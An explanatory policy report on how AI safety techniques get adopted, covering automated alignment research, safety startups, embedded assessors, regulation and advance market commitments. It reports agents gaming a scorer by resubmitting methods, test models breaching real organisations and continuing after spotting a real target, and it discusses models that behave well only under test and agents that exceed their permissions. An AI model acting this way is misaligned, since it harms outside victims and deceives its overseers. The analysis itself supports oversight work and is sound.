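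| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal and neglects what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the others' results, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, maths or following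 instructions.

The score was how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result the training closed, or (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them. That mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only one test. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

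For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

In Anthropic's own summary, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20 per cent, a figure averaged over six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The humans also got a single attempt, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at frontier companies might have done better.

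The cost comparison is more impressive. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the chips for training. One person working for eight hours cost up to $1,200 and produced one or two untested ideas.

In a further test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This result is the most relevant to a developer's own work, but the test covered only the same ten failures, and a company has to worry about many others. The study also didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

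### Whether developers will still need outside techniques

Developers may need fewer ideas from human researchers for failures that can already be measured. Giving the AI agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference to their performance. The human ideas weren't more original either. For sycophancy, an AI judge gave them a novelty score of 36, compared with 39 for the agents' winning method.

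The agents relied heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published technique. Chen and colleagues tried removing the survey of earlier work only once, and the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The agents also relied on public tests in the main experiments, and without a test they would have had nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

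Other alignment problems, such as how to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisors, have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. The company would then be confident in an unsafe model. Even easier problems call for some caution. Anthropic's study, which used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the monitor, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

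Cheap automated research would also change the five-buyer example. If agents cut the cost of developing the technique from $10 million to $2 million, one developer would pay for it alone, since it is worth $4 million to that company. If they also cut the cost of copying to $200,000, an outside inventor could earn at most $1 million from all five developers. Anthropic has published the code for its agents, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already released a similar tool in March, so rival developers can try automated research too. Both changes make it less useful for the public to fund another fix for sycophancy. Public money would probably do more good paying for tests of failures no developer has measured yet, and for outsiders to check whether the automated fixes work.

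## The view that startups will carry safety techniques to market

Frontier developers already use outside companies to test their models, and investors have put more money into some of those companies than governments have put into whole research programmes. Supporters of startups argue that such a company can turn a safety technique into a product and have customers pay for further development, as a battery firm is supposed to do with an ARPA-E prototype. A hospital that wants to check its AI agent can then buy a working tool with a support line instead of having its engineers rebuild one from a university's paper.

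### The founders' case

Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The second round was nearly four times AI Forge's total budget of $40 million. An investor at Menlo Ventures, which led the first round, stressed that Goodfire's team came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A university group with a one-year AI Forge award would struggle to hire the same people.

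Founders also see a market far beyond a handful of developers. Rajiv Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), he argues that companies will hold back from AI until someone has measured and controlled the risk. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) illustrates the company's pitch with a $20 coding agent that causes $200 million of damage. If worry about such risks is holding businesses back, many should be willing to pay for reassurance.

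Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* reports OpenAI's claim that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or at least 125 companies, use Promptfoo's tool for testing AI applications. If 125 companies each paid $60,000 a year, Promptfoo would earn $7.5 million every year, as much as the inventor in the five-developer example could earn in total. But Promptfoo also gives away a version of its tool, so some of these companies may pay nothing.

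Software also usually needs less money than energy hardware. Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million in all when OpenAI announced that it would buy the company, while the four battery chemists need $200 million for their factory alone. Interpretability is not cheap either, as Goodfire's two rounds add up to $200 million. But Goodfire can hire gradually and sell its tools as it grows, while the chemists have to build their factory before it can make any batteries to sell.

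### What the companies sell

Goodfire's main product, Ember, decodes the activity inside a model and lets customers change the model's behaviour directly. The Arc Institute, an early partner, used Goodfire's tools to find biological concepts inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. In November 2026 Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI to monitor training runs and investigate unwanted behaviour.

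Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which developers can test how well their models can hack. The company, based in Tel Aviv and formerly called Pattern Labs, has about 35 employees. It has raised $80 million, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. OpenAI named it as an outside tester of its o3 model in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic, Google and Meta have also used it. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models by attacking them.

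AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, is for companies that sell AI agents. AIUC tests the agent in about 5,000 difficult situations, such as attempts to make it leak data or ignore its restrictions. AI systems run and analyse the tests, and people do the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. An outside auditor collects evidence about the seller's practices. The first authorised auditor was Schellman (2026), an established compliance firm. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats its tests every quarter.

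A certified company can buy insurance for what its agents do. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for customer service and sales, was the first to do so, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy can cover losses when, for example, an agent gives a customer incorrect information.

Promptfoo's customers do their own testing. An engineer writes a file containing prompts, the expected answers and the rules for scoring them. Promptfoo's software runs these tests on one or more models and reports which tests failed. A bank, for example, can rerun the tests before switching to a new version of a model to find out whether the update has broken anything.

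| Company | What it sells | Known customers or partners | Disclosed funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Tools and researchers for examining a model's internal workings | OpenAI, Arc Institute | At least $200 million |
| Irregular | Simulated networks for testing how well models hack | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | $80 million |
| AIUC | Certificates and insurance for AI agents | ElevenLabs | About €47 million |
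| Promptfoo | Software for testing AI applications | Over a quarter of the Fortune 500 | $23.6 million before its sale |

How much each company earns from frontier developers isn't public. Irregular probably gets a high share of its revenue from them, since its known customers all train large models, while AIUC and Promptfoo seem to depend mainly on other businesses.

These companies are weaker evidence that start-ups will bring publicly funded research to market. Irregular's founders had worked at IBM and Google, AIUC's came from Anthropic and METR, and much of Goodfire's team came from frontier developers. They show that people who leave an AI company can sell what they know, sometimes back to the same company. A professor with a new test and no contacts at a developer is in a different position. Gray Swan, whose founders came from a university, is closer to the usual ARPA-E start-up.

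### What happened when larger companies bought them

Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. The following year Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. All three buyers are established security companies, and the startups sold protection for AI systems to businesses. The sales probably helped the products spread, because a company that already buys its firewall from Cisco can add an AI security product to the same contract. Acquisition would have done less for a technique that has to be used during a frontier training run, since Cisco doesn't train frontier models.

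OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in 2026, is different because the buyer makes some of the models that Promptfoo tests. Businesses also use the tool to compare models from Anthropic and Google, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run agents, and to keep supporting the open-source version.

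If OpenAI does both, more businesses will have the tool and nobody will lose access to it. Rivals can copy the open code and develop it themselves, but that won't give Promptfoo a neutral owner. A bank choosing between OpenAI's model and Google's might now wonder whether Promptfoo will add a test that embarrasses OpenAI, and Google has less reason to help Promptfoo's engineers.

OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, after security breaches in summer 2026 left OpenAI's staff trying to understand their own models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The companies did not agree on an acquisition. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more in the long run as an independent company selling to several developers, according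 to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the same report. Anthropic, which had invested $1 million in Goodfire, could have lost access to Goodfire's tools if OpenAI had bought the company.

The proposed price also shows a limit of the five-developer example, in which nobody would pay more than the cost of copying an idea. Inoculation prompting is easy to copy because it can be a single sentence. A team that knows how to examine a model's internal workings is much harder to copy, so its owners can charge more. Publicly funded techniques that depend on such a team may suit a startup, while simple ones would probably spread without one.

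### Whether customers will pay for severe risks

Critics worry that a startup will work on whatever its customers want, however ambitious its founders were. A bank, for example, wants an agent that gives correct answers and keeps account details private, but it has much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its developer.

AIUC is the clearest example of the gap. Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR, which studies whether models could act dangerously on their own. Yet AIUC's first policy insured voice agents that handle tasks such as customer support and scheduling. AIUC and Promptfoo both advertise tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks of private data, which are three of the ten failures in Anthropic's study of automated researchers. AIUC also tests for hallucination. Their announcements don't list deception or reward hacking among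 the risks.

Both companies set out to serve businesses, though, so this isn't really drift. AIUC's founders planned an insurance business, and Promptfoo began in 2024 as a free program for checking prompts. Goodfire is closer to a test of the objection, because in 2025 its chief executive, Eric Ho, spoke of making neural networks easy to "understand, design, and fix from the inside out", and called this critical for safe and powerful models. Its early work with the Arc Institute was about scientific discovery, but its work at OpenAI, agreed about a year and a half later, concerns frontier training runs. Goodfire has therefore moved closer to severe risks since its first large funding round.

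It moved because a frontier developer wanted the help. Irregular likewise works on models' dangerous hacking abilities because developers need to measure them. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of scheming, cyberattacks and whether the model could help plan laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. So there is a market for work on severe risks, but it is mostly the small one described in the previous section, and the thousands of businesses in the founders' pitch are buying something else.

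Insurance won't close this gap by itself. In a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. Some people in the insurance industry told the Financial Times that such warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. Even if the estimate is right, an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. With a $10 million limit, an insurer loses as much in a $10 million accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay extra to prevent the larger one.

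Founders can reply that the same tools often serve both purposes. A program that stops a bank's agent from issuing unauthorized refunds could also stop a developer's research agent from giving itself new permissions. Goodfire has used interpretability on a DNA model and will now use it on OpenAI's models. Business customers can also sustain a company in years when developers aren't worried enough to buy much.

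The reply is convincing for permissions and monitoring, where an ordinary failure and a severe one can look much the same. It is weaker for a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends. Running another thousand customer-service scenarios would probably not expose that model, and few banks would pay to look for it. A public funder that wanted startups to work on such failures would have to pay for tests designed to find them.

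### When the tested company pays or sets the terms

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC has several roles that could conflict. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The company selling the agent pays for the testing, chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies rated the bonds of companies that paid them and the ratings became inflated.

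AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified a bad agent. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose passing a doubtful agent earns AIUC $100,000 in fees and adds a 2 per cent chance of a $10 million claim, an expected loss of $200,000. If AIUC bore all of it, passing the agent would lose it $100,000 on average. If other insurers bore three-quarters, AIUC's expected loss would be $50,000, and it would gain $50,000 on average. The ElevenLabs announcement says "leading insurers" offer the policy but doesn't give AIUC's share of the risk. Buyers should ask for that figure before they rely on the founders' argument.

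Another problem with frontier testing is that the developer controls what the tester can examine. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. All four study how AI models behave or work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the arrangement supports OpenAI's commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

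The assessors have much narrower access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if its subject can decide so much about it. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

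Some of the terms do protect the assessors. Apollo will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules make it harder for OpenAI to suppress a result, but they don't address evidence that Apollo never sees. Developers had a similar say over disclosure in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which the participating companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

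The main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, who want to fix problems during training. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may still be the most useful of the four arrangements for getting a technique adopted, because the people using the results can change the model. But the public shouldn't treat it as an audit, because a company can be a good supplier to OpenAI and still be poorly placed to tell everyone else whether OpenAI's models are safe.

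### The Irregular incidents

In the spring of 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests run with Irregular. The tests were supposed to stay inside simulated networks, and the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration left the test machines connected to the internet.

Anthropic has published the most detail. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had compromised real organisations in six of them, across three incidents, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In one incident, a model reached a production database. In another, a harmful program that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, and OpenAI's and Meta's models each compromised an outside website or service. Some victims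 may be included in more than one developer's figures, so adding the figures up wouldn't give a reliable total.

Irregular has not supplied one. It published a report on August 14 that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised as "marketing spin". Irregular said all the breaches came from one problem with its test environment, and that it had told the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the public learned about the breaches company by company over the next seven weeks. Constantin sees them mainly as a failure to manage a supplier, and less as evidence of what the models can do.

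That reading is fair about the internet connection, which also shows a drawback of having a few specialised testers. One company can build better simulated networks than four developers working separately, but one mistake can then affect all four. The developers share the blame, since any of them could have monitored the tests for traffic to the outside world and stopped them. Some of Anthropic's models also carried on after finding evidence that a target was real, which is a problem with the models regardless of who set up the network.

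Private ownership wasn't the root cause either. UK AISI, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had acted against a real software project and its developers during one of AISI's own tests (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access. Testing a model that can hack is dangerous for anyone, and a public grant to a university wouldn't make it safer unless the money also paid for containment.

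OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they will keep working with Irregular despite this failure. They may be satisfied with its repairs, but few other companies offer this kind of testing. Irregular is preparing a paper on how to contain such tests safely, which would help other testers if Irregular is frank about what went wrong.

Nobody has said publicly who will pay for the damage. Irregular and the three developers then known to be involved didn't tell Martin whether any victim was considering legal action. The breached organisations had not bought a test or agreed to take part in one, so they had no contract under which to claim. If they can't recover their losses from Irregular or its customers, the price of a hacking test won't include those losses, and a tester that spends more on containment will have to charge more than one that doesn't.

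## The view that regulation and public procurement must create the demand

The organisations that AI models broke into during Irregular's hacking tests were harmed by something they never bought, much like people who breathe the smoke from a coal plant whose electricity others buy. Supporters of regulation think developers and start-ups will spend too little on protecting outsiders, however good the research is. They want the state to create the missing demand by requiring protection or paying for it.

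### How rules created a market for scrubbers

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which irritates the eyes and throat and contributes to acid rain. A power plant can remove most of it with a scrubber, which usually brings the smoke into contact with wet limestone. London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, and American agencies were paying for research on sulphur control by the 1950s. Yet scrubbers were expensive and produced nothing a utility could sell, and in 1971 only three commercial ones were running at American power plants.

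In 1970 Congress ordered national limits on sulphur dioxide. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that inventors filed no more than four American patents a year for controlling sulphur dioxide before 1970, and at least 76 a year afterwards. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Earlier laws, passed in 1955 and 1963, had paid for research without setting national limits, and inventors had barely responded.

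Taylor and colleagues then checked whether patents followed new rules or public research spending more closely. In their broader set of patents, the timing of the rules accounted for 39 per cent of the variation and research spending for 4 per cent. In a narrower set, the timing of the rules accounted for 64 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the researchers had to choose the years in which each rule was likely to influence inventors, which makes a good fit easier to find.

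Public research probably mattered more than the 4 per cent suggests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could base its standard for new plants only on adequately demonstrated technology, and utilities disputed in court whether scrubbers qualified. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototypes at a plant in the Tennessee Valley, which contributed a good deal to the scrubbers now used around the world. The research therefore helped preserve a rule that gave companies a reason to use its results. Research funded by UK AISI could do the same for AI if it showed that a technique works well enough for a regulator to require it.

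Scrubbers improved most once utilities had to run them, which gave operators more practice than any research grant could have paid for. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Utilities learned to put trained chemical operators in charge, and operating costs fell by 17 per cent each time the cumulative electricity generated by plants with scrubbers doubled. The cost of building a scrubber halved in about twenty years, and by 1989 the best ones removed 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.

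Inventors also responded to rules they expected. Patents peaked again in 1988, while Congress was considering an acid rain law that it didn't pass. The law it passed in 1990 let plants comply by switching to low-sulphur coal, and the large market that companies had expected for a cheaper "dry" scrubber never appeared. A start-up that builds an AI safety product for a bill still in committee takes the same risk.

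### How the type of rule changed the inventions

From the late 1970s most new coal plants had to remove up to 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide. A plant that removed 97 per cent earned nothing extra. The 1990 law replaced this requirement with tradable permits, one for each ton a plant emitted, so a plant that removed more could sell the permits it no longer needed.

In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) matched patents with data from individual plants and found that inventors had responded to financial incentives. The average patent from before 1990 cut a plant's annual running costs of roughly $3 million by about $4,000, but had no measurable effect on how much sulphur dioxide scrubbers removed. There were fewer patents after 1990, but they also cut costs, and each year's worth of them raised removal by about 1.6 per cent.

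This is hard to reconcile with Taylor and colleagues' finding that most of the improvement in removal came before 1990. The two findings could both be right if the earlier gains came more from stricter standards and better operation than from patented inventions. Both support the view that companies invent what a rule rewards. A law requiring every developer to run a monitor on its agents would probably lead to cheaper monitors. Getting better monitors would require a law that rewards developers for catching more misbehavior.

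Regulators could write such a rule for sulphur because an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. The 1971 standard was 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units of heat. Nobody has an instrument that measures how likely a model is to deceive its developer. A standard for agents that exceed their permissions would be easier to write, because a regulator could at least count how often they do so in a test.

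### Promising to buy a vaccine

Governments can also create demand by promising to pay, as in the battery example of a guaranteed contract at $200 per kilowatt-hour. The best-known advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Manufacturers had a reason to hold back, because governments can push the price down once a company has built a factory and can't recover its investment. A promise made beforehand protects the company from that risk.

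In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise a vaccine for poor countries. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply it for no more than $3.50 a dose, and each received a share of the fund equal to its share of the 200 million doses that poor countries were expected to need each year (Kremer, Levin and Snyder 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*). GSK and Pfizer each initially committed to 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, on top of the price.

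By 2018 almost half the children in the eligible countries were getting the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the programme, cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is with a rotavirus vaccine that the same countries bought without such a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did.

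Critics of the programme included the MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of Doctors Without Borders, which said that 82 per cent of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, the only two suppliers until December 2019. The Serum Institute of India then agreed to supply the vaccine for $2 a dose, 43 per cent below the starting price, according to Gavi (2020), the alliance that ran the programme. Usher (2020) reported in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that donors moved the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund two days after that contract.

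The vaccine nearly existed already, with versions for developing countries in late clinical trials, and this is the most important limit on applying the example to AI safety. The $1.5 billion paid mainly for factories and supply, so it is weak evidence about whether a promise to buy can bring about an invention. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) conclude in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best terms depend heavily on how far development has got. When a product is still far from ready, the funder knows much less than the researchers about whether it will work.

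### Promising to buy carbon removal

Frontier, a group of companies that buy carbon removal together, is closer to a test of this view. In 2022, when only about a dozen companies were working on carbon removal, it promised to buy $1 billion of it by 2030. It added $915 million in June 2026, with Anthropic among the buyers, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

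Frontier's larger contracts are usually worth $10 million to $50 million, and buyers pay the agreed price only if the carbon removal is delivered. According to Frontier's guidance for applicants, younger teams can get between $250,000 and $1.5 million in grants or advance purchases. A fund built on demand-pull therefore still includes some technology push, because a team with no pilot plant needs money before it delivers.

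Frontier's *Progress* page shows that by October 2026 Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, or roughly $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 per cent of the contracted amount. Some of the delay is natural, since many of the plants don't exist yet. Arbor, for example, has a $41 million contract for carbon removal from a Louisiana plant that should open in 2028, according to Latitude Media. Frontier warns that some deliveries may never happen.

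Hundreds of companies now work on carbon removal, and Frontier probably deserves some of the credit. But Frontier doesn't expect voluntary buyers to support the industry indefinitely, so its new contracts must identify a source of long-term demand, such as regulation or government purchases. Its buyers also benefited from an independent registry and measurement protocol for permanent carbon removal technologies, neither of which existed in 2022. Buyers of AI safety techniques would need equivalent ways to check what they were paying for.

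### What a commitment for AI safety would have to specify

In the earlier example, a technique costs each of five developers $1.5 million to install, is worth $1 million to each, and spares other people $10 million of damage per installation. A public agency could promise $600,000 to each developer that installs a version passing an agreed test. Each developer would then gain $100,000, and the public would pay $3 million to avoid $50 million of damage. If the technique still had to be developed, at a cost of $10 million, the agency could also pay the inventor $2 million per installation, bringing the total to $13 million. A law requiring installation could achieve the same five installations at no cost to taxpayers, but each developer would lose $500,000 and would want the cheapest version that complied.

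Doing the arithmetic is easier than writing the contract. If the agency wanted a monitor that catches agents exceeding their permissions, it would have to set a minimum catch rate and limit how much the monitor slows the agent down. It would also have to limit false alarms, since a monitor could catch every violation by flagging every action. Somebody other than the seller would have to run the test, using attacks the seller had never seen. The contract would also have to define use, perhaps as a year of operation in a released model with staff who read the alarms. Otherwise a developer could install the monitor, collect the money and ignore the alarms.

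Even a careful specification can miss what users want. In the vaccine programme, poor countries paid part of the price. Kremer and colleagues see such payments as a useful check when a product is still far from ready, because countries won't contribute to a vaccine they don't want. Developers could also pay part of the cost of a safety technique. The $600,000 subsidy works this way, since each developer must find the remaining $900,000.

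In one detailed proposal, *Assuring growth*, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) asked the British government to put £50 million into prizes, milestone payments and advance market commitments for AI assurance technology, with private donors adding more. One example was a £10 million prize for a way to prove facts about a model without revealing confidential information. An auditor could then confirm that a developer had used certain safeguards in training without seeing the training data. They also asked for £10 million in seed grants and a three-year roadmap for introducing mandatory standards where the risks are significant.

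Other proposals are less specific. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs, such as in interpretability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists advance market commitments and public procurement among the ways to encourage companies to make society more resilient to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats public grants as essential but says compulsory insurance for developers might also increase safety research. Insurers would then have a reason to pay for research, but only to prevent losses below the policy limit.

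A prize rewards the inventor once the technique works, whether or not any developer uses it, so the winner could end up like many ARPA-E teams, with a successful demonstration and no customer. An advance market commitment avoids this problem, but it suits techniques that are nearly ready, such as monitors and sandboxes. Grants and prizes seem more sensible for something like the Stanford optimiser, where nobody yet knows what a good specification would contain.

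### What the laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties on developers of the most capable models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, document and report incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It doesn't specify which techniques developers must use. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds detail. Signatories must generally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

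The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American states have mostly required companies to produce documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

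Two California bills focused on AI auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This would have rewarded developers for being audited without requiring it. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, which might have eased some concerns about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

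The White House Accord is voluntary, yet it has already helped bring assessors into OpenAI. A company can break its promise and end such an arrangement without breaking the law, so an assessor would be unwise to hire 50 people based on it.

| Measure | What it mainly asks for | Who is likely to gain customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Tests and lower risk, with outside evaluators for signatories | Evaluators and security firms, and perhaps sellers of techniques |
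| California SB 53 | Published documents and incident reports | Lawyers and compliance staff |
| New York RAISE Act | Published documents and incident reports | Lawyers and compliance staff |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | An optional certificate | Certification bodies |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Enrolment and good conduct by auditors | Auditors, if buyers trust them more |
| White House Accord | Independent assessment, by promise | Assessors, for as long as companies keep the promise |

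Unlike the sulphur standards for power plants, none of these measures sets a number that a model must meet. Their most direct effect is to create work for people who test models and write reports, so a university team with a better test could find customers quickly. A team with a better training method gains mainly from the European duty to reduce risk, and only if the Commission decides that existing methods aren't good enough. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare this with climate policy, where a duty merely to report emissions would not have driven nearly enough innovation in clean technology.

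### Government as a customer

Bonvillian and Van Atta once suggested the Pentagon as a first market for ARPA-E's technology, and the Pentagon already buys frontier AI. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI expected annualised revenue of more than $20 billion by the end of that year, so the full $200 million, if spent in twelve months, would have been about 1 per cent of its revenue. For that money, a developer might add a safeguard to the version it sells to the military, but it is unlikely to change how it trains every model.

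A buyer setting safety conditions would also need to know what to ask for. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, warned that the Pentagon had no standard, comprehensive set of AI safety tests and might therefore buy models that underperform or introduce avoidable vulnerabilities. Apollo Research, in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), urged defence, intelligence and standards officials to strengthen their testing of whether models are reliable and stay under control.

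The federal government has shown that it can put conditions on AI contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to require large language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to obtain basic documentation from the sellers. Neither condition covers AI agents that exceed their permissions. An agency could add a clause about that to the same contracts, and sellers would have to decide whether the business justified complying.

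Britain's defence ministry has a new innovation unit with £400 million a year to get technology to the armed forces faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that the unit also help grow a market of trusted suppliers and assurance firms. This is probably the better use of a government's buying power, because a £10 million contract hardly matters to a frontier developer but could pay for several years of work at a testing company like Irregular, which has 35 employees.

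### Britain's assurance market

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways hoped Britain could win a large share of a world market forecast to reach $276 billion by 2030. The forecast comes from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, and starts from $1.6 billion in 2023, so revenue would have to more than double every year for seven years. It is best read as what investors hope for, and a government that used it to decide how much support to give could waste a lot of money.

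The British government has moved more slowly than the two researchers wanted. In September 2025 it published a plan for independent AI assurance, with an £11 million innovation fund and work towards professional standards for testers. It has also invited venture investors to back alignment start-ups through the Alignment Project. These measures help suppliers but don't oblige any developer to hire one, so they are mostly technology push, even though the aim is to build a market.

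Professional standards could still make a later law easier to write. If Parliament required audits, someone would have to decide who counts as an auditor, or developers could hire whoever was cheapest.

### Weak rules, captured rules and escape

Opponents of regulation fear that a law will lock in whatever methods exist when legislators write it, and the history of sulphur regulation gives them some support. After the 1979 standard, inventors largely gave up on cleaning coal before burning it, because that removed less than 30 per cent of the sulphur. The technology they abandoned was the weaker one, but a regulator who knows less about AI than the EPA knew about sulphur pollution could easily lead inventors to abandon the stronger one.

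Taylor and colleagues' answer is to set the required result, let companies choose the method, and revise the standard about every five years. Five years is far too long for AI, where DARPA plans to revise its list of research problems every six months. Europe's law partly avoids the problem by requiring evaluations that reflect the state of the art, a standard that can change without a new vote. But developers then have to guess what the Commission will accept.

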